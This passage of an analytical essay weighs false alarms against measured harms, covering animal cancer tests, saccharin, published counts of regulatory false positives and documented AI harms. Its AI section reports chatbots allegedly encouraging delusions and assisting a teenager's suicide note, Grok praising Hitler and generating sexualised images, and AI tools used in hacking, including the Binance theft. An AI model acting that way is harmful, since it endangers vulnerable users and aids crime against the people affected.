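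These are good arguments that selection cannot explain the whole 52%, but they do not show that the positive chemicals are harmless to people. A drug that causes tumours in rats might also cause a few in patients. The high-dose explanation also does not rule out a real hazard for workers, whose exposure may be much closer to the rats'. Pearce, Blair and colleagues (2015) defend IARC's methods in *IARC Monographs* and stress that its groups identify hazards and do not predict the size of the risk, which is what much of the Ames and Gold objection is about.

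### Saccharin

Saccharin is the best-known case of a high dose giving a misleading result. In the 1970s, Canadian government scientists fed rats and their offspring a diet that was 5% saccharin. About a quarter of the male offspring developed bladder tumours, compared with none of the unexposed males. Newspapers calculated that a person would need to drink about 800 cans of diet soda a day to get an equivalent dose.

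The US Food and Drug Administration proposed a ban on saccharin in March 1977. A 1958 law, the Delaney clause, prohibited any food additive that caused cancer in people or animals, whatever the dose. Saccharin was then the only artificial sweetener on the American market, and the proposal angered many dieters and people with diabetes. In November Congress suspended the ban and required a label warning that saccharin had caused cancer in laboratory animals.

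Forecasts of how many people would fall ill were almost useless. In 1978 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences compared several ways of extrapolating from the rats to people. The expected number of extra bladder cancers among Americans over a 70-year period ranged from less than one to more than a million, depending on the method.

Evidence from people was more reassuring. In 1980 the US National Cancer Institute published a study comparing about 3,000 patients with bladder cancer to 5,800 other people. Users of artificial sweeteners had no higher risk overall, though some subgroups appeared to. Such a study could not exclude a very small effect, so the label stayed.

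Research on how the tumours formed settled the matter. Rat urine contains a lot of protein and calcium phosphate. At very high doses, sodium saccharin changes the urine so that these form tiny crystals, which scratch the lining of the bladder. The lining keeps growing back, and some rats eventually develop tumours. Other sodium salts, including a form of vitamin C, can have the same effect. Human urine has a different composition and does not seem to form the crystals. IARC moved saccharin from Group 2B to Group 3 in 1999, and Congress repealed the warning label in 2000.

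Saccharin counts as a false alarm because the extrapolation from rats to people failed. The rat experiment itself was sound, and later work confirmed that sodium saccharin causes bladder tumours in rats. The tumours came from the kind of injury and regrowth that Ames and Gold describe, but we cannot tell from one case how many other positive tests have the same explanation.

### What a positive test is worth

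The formula for predictive value also applies to animal tests. Suppose researchers test 1,000 chemicals, 100 of which cause cancer in people. If 500 chemicals test positive, including all 100 human carcinogens, then 20% of the positives are true and the other 400 are false alarms. A demonstration in a stand-in can therefore miss few or no real hazards and still raise many false alarms. In this example, a negative result is much more informative than a positive one, because none of the 500 chemicals that test negative cause cancer in people.

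Wilbourn and colleagues used the same reasoning in 1986 and, assuming that about as many chemicals cause cancer in people as in animals, concluded that false positives were very rare. In the example, that would mean 500 human carcinogens instead of 100, and every positive would be true. They admitted that the argument "breaks down" if human carcinogens are much rarer than animal ones. Nobody has measured how common human carcinogens are, so both sides can agree that the tests catch nearly all the known ones and still disagree about what a positive result means.

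Researchers also cannot measure the false positive rate directly, because they have no long list of chemicals known not to cause cancer in people.

How scientists choose and study chemicals could make the 20% figure too low or too high. If they are good at choosing suspicious chemicals, well over 10% of those tested may be real hazards. If 25% are, half of the positive results would be true, though that rate would not apply to chemicals picked at random.

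Most chemicals that test positive in animals have no human data to check the result against. In 1986 Wilbourn and colleagues counted 540 agents that IARC had evaluated without any studies of cancer in people, and 126 of them were chemicals with sufficient evidence in animals. According to *Identification of carcinogens within the IARC monograph program* (1992), fewer than 50 chemicals or mixtures were known to cause cancer in people, compared with some 250 in rodents. Fifty out of 250 is 20%, but this does not confirm the invented example, because it was undecided whether most of the other 200 cause cancer in people. Counting them all as false alarms would make the tests look worse than they are.

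The assumption that animal tests catch every human carcinogen errs in the other direction, making the tests look more accurate than they are. Researchers most easily identify carcinogens in people when the effect is strong or the exposure is heavy, and animals may respond less reliably to weak carcinogens. If the tests caught only 80% of human carcinogens, 80 of the 500 chemicals that tested positive (16%) would cause cancer in people, and the 500 that passed would include 20 human carcinogens.

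### How often IARC changes its verdicts

Re-evaluations also indicate how animal evidence holds up. IARC's list for its first 117 volumes had 119 agents in Group 1 and 505 in Group 3. By July 2026, Group 1 had grown to 135, while Group 3 had shrunk to 498 even though caprolactam had joined it. So at least eight agents must have moved from Group 3 to a higher group, unless IARC merged some entries. These totals show only the net change, so the full number of moves up and down must be larger.

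IARC took decades to move some chemicals into a higher group. It evaluated the industrial solvent trichloroethylene in 1979, 1987 and 1995 before concluding in 2012 that it causes kidney cancer in people, as Krewski and colleagues recount. In 1991 IARC put the insecticide DDT in Group 2B, largely because of liver tumours in rodents, according to *The Pine River Statement*, and it has since raised DDT to 2A. IARC moved the solvent 1,2-dichloropropane straight from Group 3 to Group 1 after young workers at a printing plant in Osaka developed bile duct cancer.

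IARC has also downgraded agents other than saccharin. It moved the weedkiller amitrole from Group 2B to Group 3 because the thyroid tumours in rodents came from a hormonal disturbance that people are much less prone to. Glass wool also moved from 2B to 3 between 1987 and 2002 (Freund, 2005, *Listing Occupational Carcinogens*).

Wilbourn and colleagues' 1986 list allows a small test of whether animal evidence predicted later verdicts. Fourteen of their 44 agents had only limited evidence in people at the time:

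| Animal evidence in 1986 | Agents | Now in Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | 8 | 6 (acrylonitrile, aflatoxins, beryllium, cadmium, nickel compounds, phenacetin) |
| Limited, inadequate or none | 6 | 1 (combined oral contraceptives) |

The difference is large, but the numbers are small and the verdicts were not fully independent of the animal tests. IARC notes, for example, that evidence other than human cancer studies helped to raise the classification of phenacetin, a painkiller. These agents were also already suspected of causing cancer in people, so the 75% success rate in the first row should not be applied to a chemical whose only evidence of harm is a positive rat test.

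IARC can also raise an agent to Group 1 because of its mechanism, without sufficient evidence of cancer in people. In 1994 it did so for ethylene oxide, a gas that hospitals use to sterilise equipment. The gas reacts directly with DNA and causes cancer in rodents, and exposed workers had damaged chromosomes in their blood cells. Studies of the workers suggested a cancer risk but were not conclusive. *Identifying occupational carcinogens* still lists ethylene oxide among seven workplace agents in Group 1 because of their mechanism.

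TCDD, the most toxic dioxin, followed in 1997. It acts through a receptor that works much the same way in people and rodents. By 2012 IARC also considered the human evidence sufficient, though for all cancers combined rather than any particular organ. For both chemicals, researchers had found key steps of the mechanism in people, which they could not do for saccharin.

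## What do published counts of false alarms show?

Animal tests cover only one kind of hazard, but two teams have tried to count false alarms across many kinds, from food additives to famines. Their results were opposite. Hansen and Tickner examined 88 cases that critics had described as needless regulation, and agreed with the critics about four. Green and Armstrong (2014), in *Forecasting global climate change*, examined 26 alarms, most of them about the environment or health, and judged every one false. The lists share several cases, so the choice of warnings doesn't fully explain the disagreement.

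### Four false positives out of 88

In *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (2007), Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner set out to test the complaint that precaution leads governments to regulate dangers that do not exist. They searched the literature for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation", interviewed experts, and listed the 88 alleged cases they found. A later chapter by Hansen and Tickner names them all.

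The chapter credits 28 of its 88 cases at least partly to Lieberman and Kwon's 1998 *A Review of the Greatest Unfounded Health Scares of Recent Times*. The American Council on Science and Health, a group that campaigns against what it considers baseless health fears, published the review. It includes scares in which somebody exaggerated a very small risk, as well as those with no risk at all. The 88 cases are therefore a sample of accusations against regulators rather than of warnings, so they cannot show what share of all warnings were false.

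To count as a false positive, a case had to pass two tests. A government must have acted on the suspected risk, and later evidence must have shown with at least "high confidence" that the risk was not real. The researchers looked first at the conclusions of international expert panels, then at national ones, and then at journal articles. If the experts disagreed, they usually refused to call the case false. Their 88 verdicts divide as follows:

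| Verdict | Cases | Reason for the verdict | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | There is a hazard, and people or nature are exposed to it | Radon in homes, acid rain |
| Undecided | 32 | The hazard or exposure is uncertain or disputed | Mobile phones, cyclamates |
| Unregulated alarm | 11 | No government acted | Coffee, the MMR vaccine |
| Risk too narrowly defined | 7 | Critics looked at one danger and ignored others | Nuclear power, hair dyes |
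| Trade-off | 6 | Reducing one risk would increase another | Nitrites in bacon |
| False positive | 4 | Both tests passed | Saccharin, swine flu |

Four false positives out of 88 cases is about 5%, but most of the 88 were never settled as either real or false. Among the 32 that were, 13% were false positives. That share would be 56% (36 out of 64) if all the undecided cases turned out to be false, and 6% if they all turned out to be real.

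The definition also leaves out false alarms that governments ignored, such as those over coffee and the MMR vaccine. Another example is Bendectin, a morning sickness drug that its maker withdrew in 1983 because of lawsuits claiming it caused birth defects. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the same combination of ingredients again in 2013. Adding these three cases raises the share to 7 out of 35, or 20%. Adding all 11 unregulated alarms would be a mistake, because they include the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that caused serious infections and several deaths.

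Hansen and Tickner conclude that false positives are "few and far between" compared with false negatives. Their count cannot support that comparison, because they did not count false negatives in the same way.

### Twenty-six false alarms out of 26

Green and Armstrong, who specialise in forecasting methods, looked for similar alarms in the past to predict how the alarm over global warming would end. *The Global Warming Alarm* (Green 2011) reports that experts and a literature search produced 71 candidates, of which 26 met the conditions for inclusion. The alarm had to be based on forecasts of human catastrophe caused by people's effects on the physical environment. Experts, politicians and the media had to have endorsed it, somebody had to have called for strong action, and the outcome had to be known.

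*Research to date on Forecasting for the Manmade Global Warming Alarm*, Armstrong, Green and Soon's 2011 testimony to the US Congress, explains how the forecasts were scored. Green and Armstrong each rated the forecasts' accuracy, giving −1 if the effect went in the wrong direction, 0 if there was little or no effect, and +1 if the forecast was accurate. They judged none of the 26 correct. They also judged that governments had intervened in 23 cases, done harm in 20 and helped in none. In 2011 they described these findings as preliminary and invited others to submit ratings, but the totals in the 2014 chapter are the same.

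This scale has no obvious place for a warning that correctly identified a harm but exaggerated its size. If someone forecast 30,000 deaths a year and 15,000 people died, the forecast would be inaccurate, but the effect would be neither minor nor in the wrong direction. Judging by the record of earlier warnings, this kind of error is common.

The statistician Gelman, in *An interesting but flawed attempt to apply general forecasting principles*, liked the general approach but disputed the −1 ratings for the two cases he knew about, power lines and radon. Radon is a radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the ground, and a −1 would mean that breathing it at home saves lives, which few experts believe. Gelman thought power lines probably had no effect on cancer and should have received 0. He also doubted that such limited risks were a good guide to global warming, which could do much more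 damage.

Green and Armstrong also forecast that the global temperature would stay within 0.5°C of its 2013 average for the next 100 years, but 2024 was more than 0.7°C warmer than 2013 on the satellite record they had chosen to check the forecast.

### The same warnings with opposite verdicts

Five warnings that Green and Armstrong call false concern risks that Hansen and Tickner list as real: ozone loss, acid rain, radon, second-hand smoke and mercury in fish. Current evidence supports Hansen and Tickner on the first four and mostly supports them on mercury.

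On ozone, Green and Armstrong object that the sea releases 400 times as much chlorine as CFC production did at its peak. However, rain washes nearly all sea salt out of the lower atmosphere but cannot remove CFCs. Scientists had established by 1988 that CFCs destroy ozone.

On acid rain, both teams rely on the National Acid Precipitation Assessment Program, an American research programme. Green and Armstrong report that it found little environmental damage. Hansen and Tickner cite its 1996 report, which concluded that most forests were not known to be suffering but that acid deposition had harmed some very sensitive ones, especially high-elevation spruce and fir in the eastern United States. Acid rain also killed fish in many lakes in Scandinavia and the north-eastern United States. The warning was right about lakes and some forests, but the most alarming forecasts, that forests would die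 across whole regions, did not come true. The teams therefore disagree partly about how much of the predicted damage must occur for a warning to count as correct.

The radon warning began with uranium miners, who developed lung cancer after breathing a lot of the gas. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) extrapolated from the miners to ordinary houses and forecast up to 30,000 deaths a year. Green and Armstrong say that better studies found a small effect or none. However, a 2005 analysis that combined 13 European studies of radon in homes found that the risk of lung cancer rose by about 16% for every 100 becquerels of radon per cubic metre of air. The hazard is real, although the EPA's forecast was somewhat too high. The agency now estimates 21,000 American deaths a year, most of them among smokers.

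Second-hand smoke is also clearly harmful. The US Surgeon General concluded in 2006 that living with a smoker raises a non-smoker's risk of lung cancer by 20–30%, and IARC puts second-hand smoke in its highest category.

Mercury is the hardest of the five to judge. In the 1950s and 1960s, people in Minamata, Japan, suffered severe brain damage from eating fish that a chemical factory had contaminated with methylmercury. The modern warning is about much smaller amounts. Researchers had already studied low doses when Green argued in PJ Media's *Past Alarmism and the Future of Manmade Global Warming* (2011) that forecasters had extrapolated from high doses without checking whether low doses did any harm. A study in the Faroe Islands, where people eat whale meat as well as fish, found that children with more exposure before birth did slightly worse on some tests. A similar study in the Seychelles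 found no consistent harm.

Green and Armstrong dismiss a forecast of 630,000 American babies a year, a figure that referred to babies whose mercury exposure was above the EPA's safety level. That level includes a tenfold margin, so most of those babies would not have had measurable brain damage. Green is also right that avoiding fish has drawbacks, and American health agencies now tell pregnant women to eat fish that are low in mercury. Mercury is a real hazard, but the number of children harmed is uncertain.

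Several of Green and Armstrong's other verdicts are also wrong. They say that there is no scientific evidence that lead from car exhausts did harm, that any link between BSE and the human disease is unconfirmed, and that salmonella has probably never been present inside eggs. One common type of salmonella infects hens' ovaries and can get into an egg before the shell forms. The British minister who said in 1988 that "most" egg production was infected overstated how common infection was.

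### Did Hansen's team call too many risks real?

Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, approved of counting false positives but argued that Hansen's team had labelled many uncertain risks as "real". According to Cox, they sometimes treated deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values, and statistical associations as proven causes. In one case, their reason for calling a risk real was that a company had contaminated its own product. Criteria like these could lead the team to classify a non-existent risk as real, which would be another explanation for why they found so few false positives.

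The list gives Cox some support. Hansen and Tickner require high confidence before they call a risk false but state no matching threshold for calling one real. Their definition, a hazard plus exposure, can also cover a trace of a dangerous substance that is very unlikely to hurt anyone. Four of the 28 "real risks" look doubtful:

- The flavouring monosodium glutamate has not produced consistent reactions in controlled trials.
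- Homocysteine, an amino acid in the blood, is more common in people with heart disease, but vitamins that lower it did not prevent heart attacks in large trials.
- Bottles of Perrier water contained only traces of benzene in 1990.
- Sydney's water company reported parasites in the supply in 1998, but health officials found no rise in the illnesses they cause.

If these four cases were undecided, 4 of the 28 settled cases, or 14%, would be false positives. If all four were false positives, the share would be 8 of 32, or 25%. Either way, most of the settled accusations against regulators would be mistaken.

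Hansen's team replied to Cox in 2007. In their later chapter, Hansen and Tickner accept that such judgements are partly subjective and that other researchers might sort the cases differently. They say they have tried to make their method clear enough for others to repeat, and that the large number of cases makes them confident in the main result. A large number of cases helps if the errors are random, but not if the definition of a "real risk" causes many errors in the same direction.

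### What happened in the accepted cases

The swine flu programme was the most expensive mistake for which Hansen and Tickner give detailed costs. In January 1976, twelve soldiers fell ill at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, and one died after a forced march. Their virus resembled the one that caused the 1918–19 flu, which killed 40–50 million people. Experts believed that a new strain had never appeared without causing a major epidemic, and that new strains often appeared late in one season and spread widely the next. A popular theory that big epidemics came every eleven years also predicted one for 1977.

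In March, President Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole population. A government scientific adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of an epidemic, but the advisory committee never really discussed this. British researchers then injected six volunteers with the virus, and only four developed symptoms, all minor.

The epidemic did not come. About 40 million people received the vaccine before the Center for Disease Control suspended the programme in December because it had received 107 reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, including six deaths. The disease affected one in 100,000–200,000 vaccinated people but fewer than one in a million others. At those rates, 200 to 400 of the 40 million vaccinated people would develop the disease, most of them because of the vaccine. The warning about the vaccine was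 based on measured harm, and later reviews supported it. The programme cost more than $100 million, and the government paid another $83 million in compensation.

Hansen and Tickner do not think the decision was obviously wrong at the time. The 1957 flu epidemic killed about 70,000 Americans and cost the country $7 billion. A 2% chance of preventing a similar epidemic would have justified spending $135 million on financial grounds alone.

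Southern corn leaf blight is a fungal disease that destroyed about 15% of the American corn crop in 1970. Most of the country's corn shared a genetic trait that left it vulnerable. The US Department of Agriculture expected the blight to return in 1971 and decided that farmers should plant more corn to make up for the losses. The blight returned but did much less damage, probably because the weather changed. This case fits the definition of a false positive poorly, because the danger was real, the forecast was wrong only about its size, and planting extra corn is not what most people mean by regulation.

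Food irradiation kills insects and bacteria with gamma rays, X-rays or electron beams. The FDA approved it for canned bacon in 1963 but withdrew permission in 1968, after a review found that animals fed irradiated food had fewer surviving offspring. The agency gave no new approvals until the 1980s. Radiation creates many new compounds in food, and scientists could not isolate and test them all. They also could not build in a safety margin by testing very high doses, because the animals refused to eat the food.

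In 1981 the World Health Organization concluded that food irradiated at up to 10 kilograys was safe to eat. Virtually all the compounds that irradiation produces also occur naturally in food or form during cooking. The FDA reviewed more than 400 animal studies and found only five that were good enough to support safety on their own, but it allowed the irradiation of spices in 1983 and later of fruit, meat and eggs. Hansen and Tickner count only the fear of harm to consumers as a false alarm, and leave open whether irradiation poses risks to workers.

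Saccharin is the remaining case. In all four, people inferred more than anyone had measured:

| Case | What people had measured | What they inferred | Grade of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swine flu | Twelve sick soldiers, one death | A national epidemic | 3 |
| Southern corn leaf blight | Heavy losses across the country in 1970 | Similar losses in 1971 | 5 for 1970, but a forecast for 1971 |
| Food irradiation | Fewer surviving offspring in animals | Harm to consumers | 2 |
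| Saccharin | Bladder tumours in rats | Bladder cancer in people | 2 |

The warnings about radon and ozone went beyond the measured harm and were right, so going beyond it does not by itself explain the false alarms. The definition used for the table also makes false alarms of this kind more likely to appear in it. Coffee and the MMR vaccine, two false alarms that began with real patients, are missing only because no government acted on them.

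### Sorting the two lists by evidence

Neither team sorted its cases by whether the harm had been measured. Green and Armstrong describe each of their 26 alarms briefly, but in enough detail to sort them roughly this way. In the table below, "vindicated" means the warning was right about the kind of harm, even if it exaggerated the amount.

| Evidence when the alarm began | Vindicated | False alarm | Averted or undecided |
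|---|---|---|---|
| Illness or damage counted where the warning applied (6) | 2: listeria in cheese, salmonella in eggs | 1: mercury in vaccines and autism | 3: soil erosion, power lines, pollution and breast cancer |
| Harm counted in workers, in animals or at higher doses (10) | 6: leaded petrol, asbestos, second-hand smoke, acid rain, radon, mad cow disease | 0 | 4: fluoride in water, organophosphate insecticides, dioxin in poultry, mercury in fish |
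| A trend, a model or a mechanism (10) | 1: CFCs | 5: famine (Malthus), timber shortage, eugenics, famine (Ehrlich), global cooling | 4: DDT and cancer, supersonic airliners, *The Limits to Growth*, phone masts |

By this count, nine of the 15 settled alarms (60%) were right, whereas Green and Armstrong found none that were. The figure for the whole list could range from 35% to 77%, depending on how the other 11 are settled.

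Warnings based on measured harm were right in two of three settled cases, and those based on extrapolation in seven of twelve. The rates are too close, and the cases too few, to show a difference. The extrapolated warnings differed much more among themselves. Those that started from harm in animals, at higher doses or in a more heavily exposed group were right in all six settled cases, while those based on a trend, a model or a mechanism were right in one of six. Many of the failures involved long-term trends. In 1970, for example, the ecologist Kenneth Watt calculated that the world would be eleven degrees colder by 2000 if the recent cooling continued.

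This result agrees with the seven well-known warnings discussed earlier but does not independently confirm them, because leaded petrol, mad cow disease and Ehrlich's famine are in both groups. Anyone sorting old warnings also knows how they turned out, which can influence the sorting. Some of the verdicts are debatable too. For example, airlines bought so few supersonic planes that nobody found out what a large fleet would have done to the ozone layer.

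Hansen and Tickner's list is harder to sort because most entries are only a few words long, such as "Pesticides". About five of the 28 real risks clearly began with harm that people had already counted: air pollution in the United States, heart-valve damage from the diet drug combination fen-phen, blood clots from some contraceptive pills, breast cancer from hormone replacement therapy, and a "dead zone" in the Gulf of Mexico with too little oxygen for sea life. None of the four false positives was based on measured harm of the predicted kind at the predicted time, so warnings based on measured harm were right in five of five cases. Adding the warnings about coffee, the MMR vaccine and Bendectin, which all began with real patients, lowers this to five of eight (63%). If the other 23 real risks were all extrapolated, extrapolation would be right in 23 of 27 cases (85%). Adding just three cases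 changes which kind of evidence looks more reliable, so the list gives no usable rate for either.

### A count that began with controversies

Both teams started with warnings that somebody already believed were false or wanted to compare with a false one. Allan Mazur of Syracuse University used a fairer sample of 31 public controversies from 1948 to 1971, which Edward Lawless had listed in a 1977 book before scientists had settled many of them. Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of Mazur's 2004 book, reports that 18 of the warnings (58%) proved valid and 13 did not. With so few cases, chance alone could easily move that percentage by 15 points or more.

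Mazur looked for signs that could have distinguished true warnings from false ones at the time. Warnings that reached the press from scientists doing normal research at recognised institutions were true more than twice as often as those from government officials or campaigners. Warnings that appeared on their own were more likely to be true than those that came when the news was already full of health scares. The amount of publicity did not distinguish true warnings from false ones.

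Mazur's verdicts are open to dispute too. Mazur's review treats the 1959 alarm over cranberries as false, while Hansen and Tickner call it undecided. The weedkiller on the cranberries was amitrole, which IARC has since downgraded to "not classifiable". That is a good reason to doubt the danger, but it doesn't provide the high confidence that Hansen and Tickner require.

Resources for the Future's *Does the Media Raise False Alarms About Technological Risks?* lists the topics of Mazur's cases. They range from thalidomide, where doctors had already seen the injured babies, to cyclamates, artificial sweeteners that the United States banned after tests on rats. Mazur classified the cases by who raised the alarm and how the press covered it, not by whether anyone had measured the harm. No later count seems to have compared cases on that basis either.

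## Which harms from AI have been measured?

People have measured some harms from AI much better than others. Investigators have traced some deaths to cars that were steering themselves. Economists have measured a shortfall in young people's employment but disagree about its cause. Most claims that chatbots have driven people to suicide are still before the courts.

Bengio, Clare and Prunkl's *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), to which more than 100 experts contributed, reviews the evidence on general-purpose AI, meaning systems such as chatbots that can do many kinds of task. AI Governance Tracker's summary, also titled *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), lists scams, fraud, blackmail and fake sexual images as well-documented harms. According to Computer Weekly, the experts could not say how large these harms are because nobody collects systematic data on how common or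 severe they are. The experts also judged that AI systems could not yet cause a loss of control, in which systems act against human intentions and people can no longer correct or stop them.

### What the incident databases count

The AI Incident Database is one of two databases that try to count AI incidents of every kind. Human editors have run it since 2020, and it accepts documented cases where an AI system caused or nearly caused harm. It has 362 incidents for 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The editors added 109 incidents between February and April 2026, which took the numbering to 1,470, but Atherton notes in *AI Incident Roundup* (2026) that some of the new entries describe older events.

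The OECD's monitor relies on software. *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that a news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. The monitor found 435 incidents in January 2026, the highest monthly figure up to then, and averaged 326 a month over six months. At that rate it would find about 3,900 a year, more than ten times the other database's total for 2025. The other database's editors are stricter about how far AI must be involved, and they depend heavily on English-language media and prominent cases.

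The OECD monitor's full list includes both incidents and "hazards", which are events that could plausibly lead to harm, so its total mixes measured harm with predictions. The list had about 19,533 entries when the newest was dated 1 December 2026. That entry was about warnings that advanced AI could cause a worldwide collapse in asset prices.

The rise in both counts does not show that AI is becoming more dangerous to use. The AI Incident Database's yearly count rose by 55% between 2024 and 2025, while weekly users of OpenAI's ChatGPT rose by more than 160%, from about 300 million in December 2024 to about 800 million in October 2025. If incidents had kept pace with chatbot use, the database's count would have risen much faster than it did. This comparison is rough, because many incidents have nothing to do with ChatGPT.

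Journalists have also become more interested in AI. *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026), a presentation of the OECD's data, reports that the number of incidents has risen while their share of all AI-related news events has stayed stable. Using the share adjusts for increased news coverage of AI, but not for increased use of it. The share could also stay flat while harm grew if newspapers ran more stories about AI companies' profits. In a survey of business leaders, which does not depend on news coverage, Stanford HAI found that 8% of organisations reported an AI incident in 2024, and 8% did in 2025. Among those that did, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%.

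A larger problem is that every entry counts equally, however severe the harm. In July 2025 the chatbot Grok praised Hitler, and its maker deleted the posts. That incident adds as much to the total as a fatal crash would. To find out how much harm AI has done, one has to look at each kind of harm separately.

### Deaths in cars

The best-established deaths from AI involve driver-assistance systems, which steer and brake but need a person to keep watching the road. In April 2024 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration closed an investigation of Autopilot, Tesla's system. The agency had started with 956 crashes in which Autopilot was allegedly in use and set aside about half, for example because another driver was at fault or there was too little data. At least 13 of the remaining 467 were fatal. In 211 crashes, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive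 driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard. Those crashes killed 14 people and injured 49.

The agency concluded that Autopilot let drivers do too much with too little supervision, and it described the drivers' behaviour as foreseeable misuse. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami held Tesla one-third responsible for a 2019 crash in which a car on Autopilot killed a 22-year-old woman while the driver was reaching for a dropped phone.

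These figures show that people have died in crashes where an AI system was steering and failed to stop, but they don't show that driver assistance increases deaths overall. To test that, researchers would need to compare deaths per mile with and without the system on the same kinds of road. Drivers use Autopilot mostly on motorways, which have fewer crashes per mile, so a comparison that ignored road type would make it look safer than it is.

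### Fraud and fake sexual images

In early 2024 an employee of the engineering company Arup in Hong Kong paid out about $25 million after a video call in which the chief financial officer and other colleagues were all AI fakes. Many frauds are smaller and aimed at private individuals. Stanford HAI describes swindlers who used fake videos of the Chinese actor Jin Dong to persuade fans, mostly older women, that they were in a relationship with him, and some of the fans sent money.

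AI clearly played a part in these cases, but its share of all fraud is much harder to measure. When the American retail chain Joann went bankrupt in 2025, criminals copied its website and took payments for goods that never arrived. AI tools make such copies quicker to produce, but criminals were building fake shops long before those tools existed. Victims' complaints usually record how much money they lost, but not how the website was made.

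Fake sexual images are easier to attribute to AI because an AI system produces the image itself. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok produced in 11 days around the start of 2026. From these it estimated that about 3 million were sexualised and that about 23,000 of those appeared to show children. The sample is large enough to make the first estimate reliable, but the second rests on only about 100 images and could be a fifth too high or too low by chance. The group also counted people in swimwear and did not check who had consented, so the number of victims is unknown.

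The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes images of child abuse, counted 3,440 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, up from 13 in 2024. Better detection is very unlikely to explain an increase that large.

### Jobs for young people

*No Widespread Displacement*, an August 2026 paper by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University, reported that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. They found the gap only among people at the start of their careers.

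The Banque de France's *Generative AI* (2026) also found that, since late 2022, permanent hiring of young people in France has fallen more in occupations exposed to AI than in others, with no discernible fall in the total number of people employed. These two results are compatible. Suppose a firm with 1,000 staff normally hires 50 young people a year to replace those who leave. If it hires 40 instead, youth hiring drops by 20% but the workforce shrinks by only 1%.

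Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, according to a November 2026 report by the news site Head Topics. Youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests that something else was reducing it. Two other plausible causes are the sharp rise in interest rates in 2022 and overhiring during the pandemic by technology companies, which employ many young programmers. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so a decline from any of the three causes would have begun at about the same time.

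The American and French comparisons between exposed and unexposed jobs address part of this problem, because higher interest rates should hurt both. They don't rule out a slump confined to technology companies as a cause. The fall in young people's employment has therefore been measured, but AI's share of it is not settled, and the Canadian result is a good reason not to assume it is the same everywhere.

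### Cyberattacks and the Binance theft

At the start of 2026, criminals and state-backed hackers were using AI mainly to prepare attacks on a larger scale, and AI systems were not yet carrying out attacks entirely by themselves, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 examines AI capabilities, risks and safeguards*. The case closest to a fully autonomous attack was a spying campaign that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, disclosed in November 2025. Hackers whom the company linked to the Chinese state had used Claude against about 30 organisations, and only a few of the attempted break-ins succeeded. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80–90% of the work.

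By far the largest loss came in October 2026, when hackers stole $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The Korea Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $6.3 bil. attack* (2026) gives the stages of the attack:

1. In June, an employee on the team that looks after Binance's wallets, which store cryptocurrency, downloaded a tool that the hackers had tampered with. Binance found out and replaced the computer, but the hackers had learned who worked on the team.
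2. In September, a software engineer who was looking for a new job had an online interview with the head of an invented company and downloaded malicious code.
3. On 20 October, the hackers used that engineer's computer and one of Binance's own AI tools to take control of two wallet developers' computers.
4. On 29 October, they used the second developer's computer and the first developer's stolen credentials to start the theft. They emptied five wallets of one currency in four minutes and were still taking others almost four hours later.

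Binance froze about $2.85 billion and said it would repay its customers. The FBI blamed North Korean hackers, and North Korea denied it.

Only the third step involved AI. The security executive Ori Segal argued in The Jerusalem Post that the victim's AI tool was the one new feature of the attack and that the attacker needed no AI for the other steps. Michael Barnhart, a researcher at the security firm DTEX, told Reuters that experts had been warning about fake job interviews for years.

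How much of the loss to attribute to AI depends on whether the hackers could have reached the two developers' computers another way, and they probably could have. In February 2025 the FBI blamed the same North Korean group for stealing about $1.5 billion from another exchange, Bybit, and that attack also went through a developer's computer, with no known help from the victim's AI. Still, the hackers had started with an engineer who could not move the money, and the third step did get them to developers who could. The $6.3 billion is a measured loss from an attack that used AI, but it would be a mistake to count all of it as harm that AI caused.

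### Suicides and delusions

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of eight American states sued OpenAI, as Florida had in June. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and either assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI also faces more than a dozen private lawsuits, according to Tech Policy Press. The company says that it has built strong protections for younger users and wants to work with the states.

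One of the first private lawsuits concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died in April 2025. His parents allege in their complaint that ChatGPT discussed suicide with him for months and offered to help him write a suicide note. OpenAI replied that he had broken its terms of use and that the chatbot had urged him more than 100 times to seek help.

The deaths are not in doubt, but, as with the MMR vaccine, the possibility of coincidence makes it hard to establish the cause. About nine in every 100,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year. If ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users in late 2025 were typical, about 72,000 of them would die by suicide in a year even if the chatbot had no effect. Some of them would have talked to it about their plans. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of its weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, had conversations with clear signs of suicidal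 planning or intent.

By the same arithmetic, a real effect could easily go unnoticed. If chatbots raised the suicide rate among their users by 1%, they would cause about 720 deaths a year, many more than the lawsuits describe, but national statistics would barely change. Chatbots might also prevent some suicides, which would be just as hard to detect.

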